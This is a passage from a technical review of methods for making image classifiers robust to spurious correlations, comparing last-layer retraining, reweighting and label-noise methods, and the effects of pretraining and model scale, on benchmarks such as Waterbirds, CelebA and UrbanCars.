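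$$\mu_i = \frac{\beta_{y_i}\, e^{-\gamma \hat{p}_i}}{\sum_j \beta_{y_j}\, e^{-\gamma \hat{p}_j}}$$

where γ sets how strongly poor predictions count and β is one divided by the number of held-out images with that label. The last layer then minimizes the weighted loss plus a penalty on the distance from its old weights. The AFR weights stay fixed while it does so.

With γ = 4, an image whose correct label has a predicted probability of 0.1 weighs e^(4 × 0.8), or about 24.5, times as much as an image with the same label at 0.9. An image at 0.5 weighs about 5 times as much as the one at 0.9. When the labels differ, β also affects the ratio. CelebA has 5.7 non-blond people for every blond one, so an image of a blond person at 0.1 weighs about 140 times as much as an image of a non-blond person at 0.9. With γ = 0, only β affects the weights, and AFR reduces to class-balanced retraining with a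 penalty that keeps the layer's parameters near their old values.

AFR can use a fully trained network because it uses only images held out from that network's training. JTT has to stop training its first network early because it uses that network's mistakes on the training images. On average, AFR took 6% longer than standard training, compared with 205% longer for JTT.

On Waterbirds with γ = 4.4, the four groups carried 23%, 15%, 31% and 31% of the total weight, which is close to balanced. However, this balance requires giving a few images very large weights. The held-out fifth of the training set has 959 images but only about 11 waterbirds on land. If those 11 carry a quarter of the weight, the effective sample size, 1/Σμ², is at most 176.

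AFR reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.4% on Waterbirds but only 82.0% on CelebA, and Qiu and colleagues traced the lower score to the weights. The network predicts blond men poorly, but blond women are so much more numerous that they make up most of the poorly predicted images. If the network misclassified 53% of the 277 blond men in the held-out fifth and 15% of the 4,576 blond women, the errors would include about 147 men and 686 women. A higher γ raises the weight of both. At γ = 4, accuracy on both blond groups rose while accuracy on the non-blond groups fell.

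A better formula is unlikely to fix this. A small neural network trained to find the best balancing weights from only the first network's predictions and the correct labels couldn't balance the groups in CelebA either. With the true group labels, the same held-out images gave a worst-group accuracy of 86%.

AFR seems to need very few group labels for tuning. Tuned on 0.5% of the Waterbirds validation set, about five images, it came close to its best worst-group accuracy, while DFR fitted to the same images did worse than standard training. But five images are too few to measure accuracy on four groups well, so this result mostly means that AFR's settings matter little on Waterbirds, where every γ from 0 to 30 improved on standard training. On CelebA, DFR overtook AFR as more group labels became available.

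### A free lunch?

Class-balanced retraining did well on Waterbirds partly because the validation images were already balanced, so LaBonte and colleagues also tried it using only the training set. They held out a small part of that set (5% in the main experiment), trained a class-balanced network on the rest, and fitted a new last layer to the held-out part. The table compares the best result from four splits with two alternatives.

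| Procedure | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-balanced training on the full training set | 72.6% | 66.3% | 60.2% | 67.4% |
| Same, then a new last layer on the same images | 71.0% | 66.9% | 61.9% | 67.0% |
| Last layer on a held-out part | 77.4% | 73.0% | 77.9% | 63.0% |

They called this a "free lunch" because it raised worst-group accuracy on three datasets, by more than 17 points on CivilComments, without additional data or labels. The held-out part is as skewed as the rest, so they could not explain why retraining on it should reduce reliance on the spurious feature.

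On Waterbirds, class-balanced retraining gained 20 points over class-balanced training when it used validation images, but only about 5 when it used held-out training images. Holding out 5% of the training set gives about 240 images, including roughly three waterbirds on land, so the smaller gain reflects a shortage of data as well as the skewed backgrounds.

AFR also uses held-out training images and still reached 90.4%, which suggests that its weights help considerably beyond class balancing alone. Its larger held-out set may also have helped, and so may tuning, because AFR uses worst-group accuracy on the validation set to select its settings and stopping time.

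### An explanation that the measurements did not support

Hill and colleagues, including two of the original authors, proposed and then tested an explanation for the free lunch. The explanation starts from neural collapse, the compression of each label's features described in the section on DFR. The features shrink toward a point determined mostly by the majority group, so the old last layer might separate the labels by their backgrounds. Retraining on uncompressed held-out features would then move the new layer toward the max-margin classifier, which has the best worst-group accuracy under certain conditions on the data.

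The explanation requires collapse during ordinary training. To check for it, they used the measure

$$\mathcal{NC}_1 = \frac{1}{K}\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_{\text{within}}\,\Sigma_{\text{between}}^{\dagger}\right)$$

where K is the number of labels, the first matrix describes the spread of features within labels, the second describes the spread between the label means, and † marks a pseudo-inverse. Complete collapse would give zero. Storing both matrices for ResNet-50 would take 150 gigabytes. The team instead estimated the trace by averaging zᵀMz over random vectors z, where M is the product of the matrices, which took about 2 megabytes. As reported earlier, the measure stayed well above zero.

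The measured features had 100,352 numbers, which is 2,048 × 49, so they probably come from the 49 image positions that ResNet-50 averages before its last layer. This weakens the result, because features at separate positions also vary with where the bird is in the picture. The 2,048 averaged features could collapse more than this measure indicates.

The evidence for the margin half of the explanation was also weak. The new layers did not reach the max-margin classifier even in long training. If margins explained the gains, groups with larger margins on held-out examples should also have higher test accuracy. The correlation between the two was about 0.3 on Waterbirds, 0.5 on CelebA and near zero on CivilComments, where the gains had been largest.

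### Better balance explains most of the gain

Hill and colleagues' experiment on group sizes, described in the section on DFR, supports a simpler explanation, that retraining clearly helps only when the held-out data are better balanced than the training data. In the most imbalanced setting, minority groups were 5% the size of the majority groups, which is close to the natural imbalance within each label on Waterbirds and among blond people on CelebA. Swin-Tiny, a transformer, showed the same pattern on both image datasets.

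The correlation between the worst-group accuracies of retrained and fully trained networks varied by dataset. It was almost perfect on CivilComments but averaged about 0.75 on CelebA, where one of the five values, each for a different held-out balance, was only 0.35. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size, so equal groups aren't always the best target.

For the 92.6% result on Waterbirds, LaBonte and colleagues trained the network on data with 5% of birds on the wrong background and its last layer on data with 50%, so the gain came from the better balance.

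On CelebA and CivilComments, the held-out data were as skewed as the training data, and Hill and colleagues suggest that the gains from retraining came from the starting network instead. Training a whole network with class-balanced sampling can lower its worst-group accuracy on these datasets, which leaves more room for last-layer retraining to improve it. Without class balancing at either stage, retraining on equally skewed data left worst-group accuracy about the same or lowered it on all four datasets. Idrissi and colleagues had already reached 82.9% on CelebA by training the whole network with class balancing, well above the 73.0% in the free-lunch experiment, although they used group labels to choose the settings.

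Retraining the last layer of a poorly balanced network with class balancing made it perform about as well as the best class-balanced network, with a small fraction of the compute. In a few combinations, such as a CelebA network trained on a class-balanced subset whose last layer was then retrained with reweighting, retraining beat every fully trained network by at least one standard deviation.

### Discarding images or reweighting them

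In group-balanced retraining on CelebA, Hill and colleagues found, as Kirichenko and colleagues had, that discarding images from the larger groups worked better than reweighting.

Two other teams found little or no difference on CelebA between discarding images and giving the small groups more weight. With group-balanced retraining, LaBonte and colleagues got 88.1% when they discarded images and 87.0% when they drew the small groups more often. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, got 86.1% from both discarding and reweighting. These two teams penalized large weights in the last layer, while the two that found a large difference used no penalty when reweighting. This fits the account of memorization in large reweighted networks, since a penalty makes it harder for the layer to fit a few heavily weighted images individually.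 Reweighting therefore seems safe in retraining as long as one also penalizes the layer's weights.

### When the group labels are wrong

Even a few errors in the group labels can undo much of the balancing. If half the validation set has 91 blond men and 1,437 blond women, and 10% of the gender labels are wrong, the group labeled "blond men" will contain about 82 men and 144 women, so DFR will retrain the last layer using a group that is mostly women.

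Stromberg and colleagues derive the general formula. Let π be the true share of each minority group, with equally common labels, and let p be the error rate. The share of images that carry a given minority group's label is then

$$\pi^{(p)} = (1-p)\,\pi + p\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - \pi\right)$$

and after someone balances the groups by these labels, the true share of each minority group is

$$\frac{(1-p)\,\pi}{4\pi^{(p)}} + \frac{p\,\pi}{4\left(\tfrac{1}{2}-\pi^{(p)}\right)}$$

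In the Waterbirds training set, 5% of each kind of bird is on the wrong background. For groups this skewed, π is 2.5%. The next table gives the true share after balancing.

| Wrong background labels | True share of each minority group after balancing |
|---|---|
| 0% | 25.0% |
| 5% | 12.6% |
| 10% | 8.2% |
| 20% | 4.7% |
| 50% | 2.5% |

A 5% error rate halves the share because mislabeled majority images are then as numerous as correctly labeled minority ones. That rate is realistic, since Wu and colleagues found a similar one among CelebA's "male" labels.

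On CelebA, worst-group accuracy for group-balanced retraining fell from 86.1% with the original gender labels to 84.1% with 5% of them flipped, 83.0% with 10% and 78.8% with 20%. On Waterbirds, it stayed near 92%. Retraining used the standard Waterbirds validation set, where each background is equally common, so flipping some background labels doesn't skew the sample.

Stromberg and colleagues propose ignoring the group labels altogether. Their method, RAD-UW, first fits a linear classifier to the unbalanced held-out features with a very strong L1 penalty, so that it relies mostly on the spurious feature. It then treats the images this classifier gets wrong as the minority and gives them more weight when fitting the final layer. It reached 92.5% on Waterbirds and 83.5% on CelebA. According to the abstract, RAD beats methods that use group labels even when those labels have only 5% noise,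 but on CelebA discarding images was still slightly ahead at 5%, and RAD-UW did not overtake it until 10%.

Checking the labels can also take little work, because the most important errors are among the images marked as minority. In the example above, someone would need to check only the 226 images marked as blond men to remove the 144 women. The nine men wrongly marked as women would remain among 1,302 blond women, where they do little harm.

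### When the class labels are wrong

AFR, SELF's loss-based version and RAD-UW all assume that images the network misclassifies tend to belong to the minority. Incorrect class labels break this assumption. Flipping 10% of the labels in the Waterbirds training set would create about 480 mislabeled images, twice the number of birds on the wrong background.

Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, avoid using the network's mistakes. Their method, POTER, compares the training images with a small reference set, made up mostly or entirely of validation images from the minority groups:

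1. Turn every image into features with a pretrained network.
2. Find the cheapest way to transport the training images onto the reference images. The cost of matching two images is the squared distance between their features, and images with different labels can't match.
3. Calculate how much the total cost would change if training image i had slightly more weight. Call this fᵢ. It is low for images that resemble the reference set.
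4. Give image i a weight proportional to e^(−fᵢ/τ), where τ controls how much the weights vary, and train the whole network once with these weights.

If a landbird on land is mislabeled as a waterbird, it gets a low weight because it looks unlike the waterbirds on land in the reference set. On Waterbirds with the original labels, waterbirds on land received 10.2 times the average weight and landbirds on land 0.31 times. Multiplying the weights by the group sizes gives birds on the wrong background about 36% of the total weight, compared with 5% if all images were weighted equally.

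POTER reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.9% on Waterbirds and 90.4% on CelebA without added label errors. Its advantage was much larger when the training labels contained random errors. KNN-RAD, in the next table, corrects labels based on the most similar images before it retrains the last layer.

| Method | Waterbirds, 10% wrong | Waterbirds, 30% wrong | CelebA, 10% wrong | CelebA, 30% wrong |
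|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFR | 58.7% | 52.9% | 69.4% | 58.8% |
| Group DRO | 72.9% | 52.2% | 66.9% | 54.8% |
| KNN-RAD | 82.4% | 68.9% | 80.0% | 70.2% |
| POTER | 89.4% | 85.3% | 87.6% | 78.2% |

Correcting labels by a vote among similar images fails badly when the errors are concentrated in the minority groups. When 60% of the labels in those groups were wrong, KNN-RAD scored 7.5% on Waterbirds, while POTER scored 78.3%. Most of a minority bird's closest neighbors then have the wrong label, so the vote would turn correct labels into wrong ones. POTER has an advantage in all these tests because it starts from validation images with correct class and group labels. It also isn't a last-layer method, so it can't repair an existing network with little computation.

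### Inferring groups without any group labels

Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, use no group labels, even to choose settings. Their neural classification tree (NCT) first trains a network to predict the labels. It then splits the images with each label into "easy" ones, which the network classified correctly, and "hard" ones, which it misclassified. NCT trains the network again with a separate output for each of the four sets, and the highest-scoring output determines the predicted label. It can repeat the split, stopping when accuracy on the worst inferred group clearly drops.

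The approach depends on how many of the mistakes are minority images. If the spurious feature matches the label in a share ρ of the images, and the first network's predictions differ from what that feature suggests in a share ε, the minority's share of the mistakes is

$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho + (1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

For ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, this gives 72%. Real networks also make other kinds of mistakes. In JTT's error set on Waterbirds, only about 46% of the images showed birds on the wrong background.

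NCT's hard outputs included 82% of the landbirds on water and 73% of the blond men, but they don't necessarily contain mainly minority images. The hard blond output also included about 26% of the blond women. Based on these rates and the training counts, it would contain roughly 1,000 men and 5,900 women.

Even so, NCT reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA. The CelebA score is higher than AFR's, but NCT's average accuracy there was 88.4%, about three points below AFR's. Garg and colleagues also quote worst-group scores of 92.5% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA for ExMap, an earlier method that also needs no group labels and groups images by heatmaps of what influenced the network's prediction. On Waterbirds, NCT still benefits indirectly from group labels, because its settings were chosen on a validation set in which Sagawa and colleagues had balanced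 the backgrounds.

### Which method fits which labels

| Labels available | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable group labels for the held-out images | DFR | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| Group labels with 10% or more errors that no one can recheck | RAD-UW | 92.5% | 83.5% |
| Class labels, plus group labels for a few images | AFR | 90.4% | 82.0% |
| No labels for the held-out images, but a budget for a few hundred | SELF with disagreement | 93.0% | 83.9% |
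| Class labels only, with time to train the whole network | NCT | 88.0% | 86.1% |
| Class labels only, with a fixed network | Class-balanced retraining | 77.4% | 73.0% |
| Many wrong class labels, plus a small set with correct class and group labels | POTER, at 10% wrong | 89.4% | 87.6% |

The Waterbirds column is not a fair comparison of the methods, because DFR, RAD-UW and SELF fitted their last layers to the balanced validation images, while AFR and class-balanced retraining used held-out images from the skewed training set. With only skewed data, the first three would probably do worse than the table suggests. CelebA is a better guide to that case because its validation set is as skewed as its training set.

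Most of these methods also use group labels to select the final model. AFR, SELF and RAD-UW choose their settings by worst-group accuracy on validation images with known groups, and the scores in the table depend on that choice. Only class-balanced retraining and NCT select a model without group labels. A team with no group labels can run AFR at a fixed γ, and a wide range of values worked well on Waterbirds. But labeling even a small random sample by group would let the team check whether accuracy on the worst group had improved.

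## Comparing training methods and pretrained networks

The table gives published test accuracies for ten of these methods. ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet is the usual network for these benchmarks.

| Method | Group labels used | Trains on validation images | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | No | 74.9% | 98.1% | 46.9% | 95.3% |
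| JTT | Validation | No | 86.7% | 93.3% | 81.1% | 88.0% |
| CnC | Validation | No | 88.5% | 90.9% | 88.8% | 89.9% |
| Group subsampling | Training and validation | No | 89.1% | not given | 85.6% | not given |
| SSA | Validation | Yes | 89.0% | 92.2% | 89.8% | 92.8% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | No | 91.4% | 93.5% | 88.9% | 92.9% |
| DFR | Validation | Yes | 92.9% | 94.2% | 88.3% | 91.3% |
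| SCER (2025) | Training and validation | No | 91.2% | 92.1% | 91.4% | 92.7% |
| POTER (2026) | Validation | Indirectly | 90.9% | 92.7% | 90.4% | 91.2% |
| NCT (2026) | None | No | 88.0% | 92.8% | 86.1% | 88.4% |

The first seven rows come from Kirichenko and colleagues, who trained the ERM and DFR networks themselves and took the other results from earlier papers. The last three rows come from Park and colleagues, Jo and colleagues, and Garg and colleagues. POTER trains its network only on training images, but it uses the validation images to set how much each training image counts.

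DFR has the highest worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, and SCER has the highest on CelebA. Readers can't judge either lead without knowing how much a method's score changes when someone else runs it.

### The same method gets different scores in different papers

Reported results differ between papers most clearly for ERM on Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues trained for 300 epochs and got a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. Izmailov and colleagues trained for 100 epochs with untuned settings and got 68.8%. Kirichenko and colleagues, whose team largely overlaps with Izmailov's, got 74.9% with the same pretrained network and number of epochs. Idrissi and colleagues got 85.5% by choosing among many settings according to worst-group validation accuracy. Because this selection used group labels, their result belongs with JTT in the table, not with ERM.

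A new method's apparent improvement depends on the baseline. JTT's 86.7% is almost 27 points above the lowest of these ERM scores and about one point above the highest.

Reported results for other methods vary too. The next table shows the lowest and highest worst-group accuracy that papers report for each method when comparing it with others. It leaves out experiments that varied the regularization, the stopping time or the base network on purpose.

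| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 60.0–85.5% | 40.3–79.7% |
| JTT | 83.8–86.7% | 75.6–81.5% |
| Group DRO | 78.6–91.4% | 86.9–90.6% |
| DFR | 91.1–92.9% | 86.9–89.4% |

Park and colleagues compare SCER with Group DRO's lowest Waterbirds score, which they took from the benchmark by Yang and colleagues. DFR's scores vary much less, which makes sense for a method with one setting to tune, though fewer teams have run it independently.

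A method's scores can differ even within a paper. In their main comparison, Jo and colleagues list AFR at 90.4% on Waterbirds and 82.0% on CelebA, the figures from the AFR paper. In their table on label noise, AFR scores 88.3% and 80.9% without added noise.

Average accuracy is also hard to compare across papers because researchers weight the groups differently. Park and colleagues list ERM on Waterbirds with an average of 84.1%, compared with 98.1% in the first table, although both networks rely on the background to a similar degree. The 84.1% must be the raw test average, while the 98.1% is the adjusted average. SCER's 92.1% is probably also a raw average, so it isn't directly comparable to DFR's 94.2%.

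### Which differences are larger than the noise?

For scores around 90% from separate papers, two standard errors of a difference are about 3.3 points on Waterbirds and 6.3 points on CelebA.

By this standard, the CelebA scores are too close to rank most of the methods. The eight methods other than ERM and JTT score between 85.6% and 91.4%, a range of 5.8 points. SCER leads DFR by 3.1 points, equivalent to classifying between five and six more blond men correctly. But JTT is clearly behind SCER, POTER and SSA.

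On Waterbirds, DFR's 92.9% is clearly ahead of subsampling, SSA, CnC, NCT and JTT, but Izmailov and colleagues got 91.1% when they replicated it, which is clearly ahead of only JTT. DFR also fits its last layer to validation images with balanced backgrounds, which four of these five methods don't train on, so its lead over those four reflects both the method and better data.

Tuning also narrows the gap between ERM and the other methods. Idrissi and colleagues' ERM network scored 79.7% on CelebA, compared with 81.1% for JTT and 88.3% for DFR. On Waterbirds, it was level with JTT but more than five points below both DFR scores.

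Average accuracy can separate methods that tie on the worst group. CelebA has 19,962 test images, so the standard error of an average is about 0.2 points, and the two ways of weighting the groups give nearly the same result. Group DRO and CnC are level on CelebA's worst group, at 88.9% and 88.8%, but group DRO's average is three points higher, or about 600 fewer errors. Jo and colleagues list LEIA, a 2026 method that makes small, low-rank changes to a trained network, with a worst-group accuracy of 85.0% and an average of 95.2%, almost the same average as ERM. NCT has a similar worst-group accuracy but an average of 88.4%. For most uses of a hair-color classifier, LEIA's result would be better, although a ranking by worst-group accuracy alone would put it below NCT.

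### The same method on 78 networks

Changing the network can matter more than changing the training method. Izmailov and colleagues fine-tuned 78 networks on Waterbirds and 78 on CelebA with ERM, then retrained each network's last layer with DFR. The networks ranged from AlexNet (2012) to the largest ConvNeXt. The team also trained 40 networks on each of two harder datasets, one of satellite photographs and one of chest X-rays.

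Before last-layer retraining, average accuracy was a poor predictor of worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, many of the networks scored around 20% on the worst group regardless of their average. On CelebA, a ResNet-101 had the highest worst-group accuracy, 51%, although its average accuracy of 95.45% was lower than ConvNeXt XLarge's 96.2%.

After retraining, the relationship between average accuracy and worst-group accuracy was nearly linear on every dataset except the X-rays, and the networks with the best average accuracy also had the best worst-group accuracy. This is useful for choosing a network for DFR, because measuring average accuracy on data like the training set requires no group labels. But the relationship holds over a very wide range of networks, and it may be little help in choosing between two whose averages differ by a tenth of a point.

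The best network on both benchmarks was a ConvNeXt Large pretrained on ImageNet-22k and then trained further on ImageNet-1k. With a retrained last layer, it reached 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA. The training on ImageNet-1k seems to matter for Waterbirds, since the same architecture reached 94.3% without it.

The 97.2% worst-group accuracy is slightly suspicious because it allows at most 18 errors among the 642 waterbirds on land. If about 43 of those birds are songbirds mislabeled as waterbirds, as the species names suggest, the network must have predicted the wrong label for at least 25 of them. Part of the gain over ResNet-50 may therefore come from fitting the dataset's labeling mistakes.

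The following table compares the effect of the network with that of the training method. All scores are worst-group accuracies after last-layer retraining. Accuracy is lower for the satellite photographs because the groups are world regions and the task has 62 classes.

| Dataset | ResNet-50, ERM | ResNet-50, group DRO with early stopping | Best ConvNeXt, ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 91.1% | 89.9% | 97.2% |
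| CelebA | 89.4% | 91.1% | 92.2% |
| Satellite photographs | 41.6% | 42.5% | 50.6% |

A better pretrained network raised the result by six points on Waterbirds and nine on the satellite photographs, while group DRO changed it by about one point in either direction. The satellite result came from ConvNeXt Small, because larger versions needed too much computation, and it beat the public leaderboard's top score of 47.6%. However, DFR had an advantage over the usual leaderboard entries because it trained on newer validation images.

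The CelebA result is less convincing. ConvNeXt's 92.2% is less than one point above SCER's 91.4% with ResNet-50, a difference of one or two correctly classified images of blond men. The paper presents all three results as significant improvements on earlier work, but CelebA's test set has too few blond men to show that for CelebA.

### Are transformers more robust than convolutional networks?

A convolutional network slides small filters across an image, while a vision transformer cuts the image into patches and uses information from all of them to represent each one. Ghosal, Ming and Li reported in 2022 that transformers pretrained on ImageNet-22k did better on spurious-correlation benchmarks than popular convolutional networks. Their ViT-B/16, a medium-sized transformer, reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.3% on Waterbirds.

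In response, Izmailov and colleagues tested ConvNeXt Large, a convolutional network pretrained on similar data. It reached 88.9% before any last-layer retraining, classifying two or three fewer images correctly than the transformer. Across their 78 networks, they saw no qualitative difference between convolutional networks and transformers.

This is good evidence that a network doesn't have to be a transformer to do well on Waterbirds, but weaker evidence that architecture makes no difference. ConvNeXt Large has more than twice as many parameters as ViT-B/16, so the comparison changes size as well as type. The team also ran every network with the same default settings and acknowledges that these suited some of the transformers badly. A better test would match the two types in size and pretraining data and tune both. Until someone does that, the pretraining data are the more likely cause of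 the advantage that Ghosal, Ming and Li found.

### Pretraining helps more than regularization

To isolate the effect of pretraining, Izmailov and colleagues used ResNet-50 throughout and changed only its starting parameters. They compared random parameters, parameters pretrained on ImageNet with labels, and parameters pretrained on ImageNet without labels using DINO, SimCLR or Barlow Twins. These three methods train a network to produce similar features for differently altered versions of the same image.

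Labeled pretraining did best overall, and the label-free methods came close. Networks that started from random parameters were not competitive on Waterbirds or the satellite photographs. The gap between random and pretrained networks was smaller on CelebA, which has a much larger training set, and Kirichenko and colleagues had also found this.

Weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, had little effect on the features. On CelebA, the network trained without it had the lowest worst-group accuracy of all those tested, about five points below the best. After last-layer retraining, the same network had the highest. Weight decay had evidently improved the old last layer, which DFR discards. Only on the satellite photographs did weight decay clearly help the features.

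The team also tried five ways of augmenting the training images. AugMix, which blends several altered versions of an image, did best on each dataset, but training without augmentation was competitive everywhere except on the X-rays. MixUp, which blends pairs of different images and their labels, helped on Waterbirds and CelebA but lowered worst-group accuracy on the satellite photographs from 42% to 30%. The code printed in the paper swaps two of the settings, so the one named "no augmentation" applies random crops and flips. The code also uses that setting for test images.

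### Larger pretraining sets have their own shortcuts

None of these benchmarks would reveal a cue that people can't see. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied traces that cameras and file compression leave in an image's pixels. For four architectures, they compared networks pretrained on ImageNet-1k with versions pretrained on ImageNet-21k, also called ImageNet-22k.

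The test classifies an image by the labeled images most similar to it. In one condition, images of the correct class share the test image's compression setting and all others have a different one. The other condition reverses this. A network that ignores compression would do equally well in both. The networks pretrained on the larger collection were consistently more sensitive to the change between conditions.

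The likely reason is that compression settings are more strongly associated with image classes in the larger collection. On a scale from 0 to 1, the association was 0.067 there and 0.047 in ImageNet-1k. Both values are small, so the team also created stronger associations by recompressing the ImageNet-1k training images according to their class. ResNet-50 networks trained on these images became more sensitive as the association grew.

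Augmentation mattered more for camera traces than for backgrounds. Training with combined color changes, blurring and conversion to gray reduced sensitivity to these traces by a large factor. A network can thus have excellent Waterbirds scores and still depend on which camera took the picture, which would be a serious fault if it were used on images from two hospitals with different equipment.

### 194 models trained on images and text

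Many current image classifiers start from models such as CLIP, which learn from pictures and captions collected from the web. One network encodes images, another encodes text, and training gives matching pairs similar features. The trained model can then classify images without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. For example, it can label a face by comparing the image's features with those of phrases such as "a photo of a person with blonde hair" and picking the most similar phrase.

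*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 public models this way. The models have 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters and were trained on 24 datasets of up to 12.8 billion images. The study measured average accuracy on ImageNet and worst-group accuracy on CelebA and UrbanCars.

UrbanCars has two spurious features, the background scene and a second object. Each image shows a city car (such as a sedan) or a country car (such as a pickup) pasted onto an urban or rural scene, along with an urban or rural object such as a traffic light or a cow. The combinations of car, scene and object form eight groups. The hardest are those in which both the scene and the object usually appear with the other kind of car.

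The table gives Spearman correlations, which are 1 if two rankings of the models agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Property of the model | ImageNet average | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of the training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Number of patches per image | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.27 |

Larger models were better on ImageNet and somewhat better on CelebA, but size did not predict worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. ImageNet accuracy also predicted it poorly. Three models that scored between 83% and 85% on ImageNet reached 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4% on UrbanCars. Izmailov and colleagues, by contrast, found a linear relationship between ImageNet accuracy and worst-group accuracy, but they had retrained each model's last layer on balanced data, a step that zero-shot classification does not include.

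The value of 0.05 depends partly on the wording of the phrases. When Sarridis and colleagues repeated the test with 80 standard phrase templates, it rose to 0.19. They treat the trend as unchanged, and size was still a much weaker predictor than data, which had a value of 0.49. But with 194 models, 0.19 is statistically significant, so it is too strong to say that size makes no difference. The models also share architectures and training data, so they provide less evidence than 194 independent models would.

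Wording also matters because nobody sets the threshold between the two labels in a zero-shot classifier. If the phrases happen to favor city cars, accuracy on country cars will be low even if the model ignores the scene.

However, a skewed threshold can't easily explain the results by group. The correlation with model size was 0.52 on images where both cues matched the car, 0.49 where only the background conflicted, 0.25 where only the object did, and 0.16 where both did. The correlation with data size was at least 0.50 in all four groups. Larger models seem to be better at using context, which helps only when the context matches the car.

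### Does making a model larger do harm?

Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in the size of their transformer. Larger transformers raised ImageNet accuracy by 2.6 points on average but lowered worst-group accuracy by 0.6 points on CelebA and 4.2 points on UrbanCars. They conclude that scaling reduces robustness to several biases at once.

The detailed results don't support a general rule. The 26 comparisons come from only 11 sets of models and use many models more than once. UrbanCars accuracy rose in 12 comparisons and fell in 13. Between the smallest and largest model in each set, it fell in all five sets from the SigLIP and SigLIP 2 families, which are variants of CLIP trained with a different loss on a Google dataset. In the other six sets, it rose in four, stayed the same in one and fell sharply in one, from 76.8% to 31.2%.

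Results are more erratic when intermediate sizes are included. One CLIP series scored 72.8%, 48.8%, 70.0% and 78.4% from smallest to largest. A team therefore can't infer a model's behavior from its size and has to test the particular model it intends to use.

### How much does curation explain?

The study's main positive finding is that training data quality matters. As evidence, it cites a 25-point difference on UrbanCars between models trained on DFNDR-2B, a filtered dataset, and models trained on an unfiltered web crawl of similar size. It attributes the whole difference to curation. The table gives mean worst-group accuracies for these and four other datasets.

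| Training data | Curation | CelebA | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonPool-1B | None | 52.7% | 62.0% |
| DataComp-1B | Filtered version of the same pool | 81.1% | 62.0% |
| CommonCrawl-2.5B | None | 77.7% | 54.1% |
| MetaCLIP2-2.5B | Balanced by topic | 84.2% | 49.7% |
| DFN-2B | Filtered by a trained network | 73.3% | 62.8% |
| DFNDR-2B | Filtered by a trained network, then "reinforced" | 78.0% | 78.7% |

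Filtering alone, as in DFN-2B, accounts for about nine of the 25 points. The other 16 appear only with DFNDR-2B, which adds dataset reinforcement. The model families also differ between datasets, which could contribute to the gap. CommonPool and DataComp may be the fairest comparison, since DataComp is a filtered version of CommonPool. Models trained on DataComp scored 28 points higher on CelebA but no higher on UrbanCars, and they may also differ from the CommonPool models in other ways.

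The study also compared datasets within matched architectures and found that larger and curated ones tended to do better. Curation probably helps, but the benefit depends heavily on the curation method and which bias the test measures. For example, MetaCLIP2-2.5B did worse on UrbanCars than the unfiltered crawl.

Some of these models do well on CelebA without using any of its training images or group labels, which may be the more striking result. The best one, a SigLIP model, reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.2%, level with DFR and group DRO on ResNet-50. It is the best of 194 models on the test set, so luck may have raised its score, but the SigLIP family averaged 87.0%.

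### Teaching an encoder to ignore the background

Waterbirds remains hard for such models. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, found that medium-sized versions of CLIP and SigLIP 2 had zero-shot worst-group accuracies of about 51%. Their remedy starts from the observation that these models represent a scene roughly as the sum of its parts:

$$z \approx v_{\text{bird}} + v_{\text{background}}$$

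Zaazou and Thomas pasted objects onto random scenes and measured the cosine similarity between the features of the whole image and the sum of the features of its two parts. The similarity was 0.91 for SigLIP 2 and 0.82 for CLIP, compared with about 0.72 to 0.75 for transformers trained on ImageNet labels. These numbers are hard to interpret because unrelated images might also score highly. If any two images had features with a similarity of 0.8, three unrelated images would score 0.84 on this measure, and Zaazou and Thomas themselves note that natural images occupy a narrow region of the feature space.

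Their method, background-invariant anchor pre-training (BAP), doesn't need the sum to be exact. It has two phases, followed by an ordinary linear classifier:

1. Cut out a bird, paste it onto many random backgrounds, and average the features that the original encoder gives these images. The bird's part stays, while the backgrounds average out to nearly the same vector for every bird. This average is the bird's anchor.
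2. Paste the bird onto new random backgrounds and train the encoder to bring the features of each image close to the anchor.
3. Freeze the encoder and fit a last layer to the Waterbirds training set in the standard way, without group labels.

Zaazou and Thomas tested BAP on two versions of Waterbirds, with 95% and 100% of birds on matching backgrounds. In the 100% version, neither the training set nor the validation set has any minority images, so DFR can't form a group-balanced set for retraining the last layer. The data-matched control trains on the same pasted images as BAP, but with ordinary class labels instead of anchors. The table gives worst-group accuracies.

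| Method | CLIP, 95% | CLIP, 100% | SigLIP 2, 95% | SigLIP 2, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New last layer on the original encoder | 61.6% | 24.5% | 67.4% | 21.9% |
| Fine-tuning the whole encoder | 72.6% | 23.8% | 70.3% | 19.4% |
| DFR | 91.3% | not run | 92.2% | not run |
| Data-matched control | 82.7% | 71.4% | 88.3% | 76.8% |
| BAP | 92.1% | 91.8% | 93.2% | 92.7% |

At 95%, BAP and DFR differ by at most one point, which is within the noise. DFR also scores about the same here as on ResNet-50, so training on huge numbers of captioned images gave no visible advantage on this benchmark after last-layer retraining.

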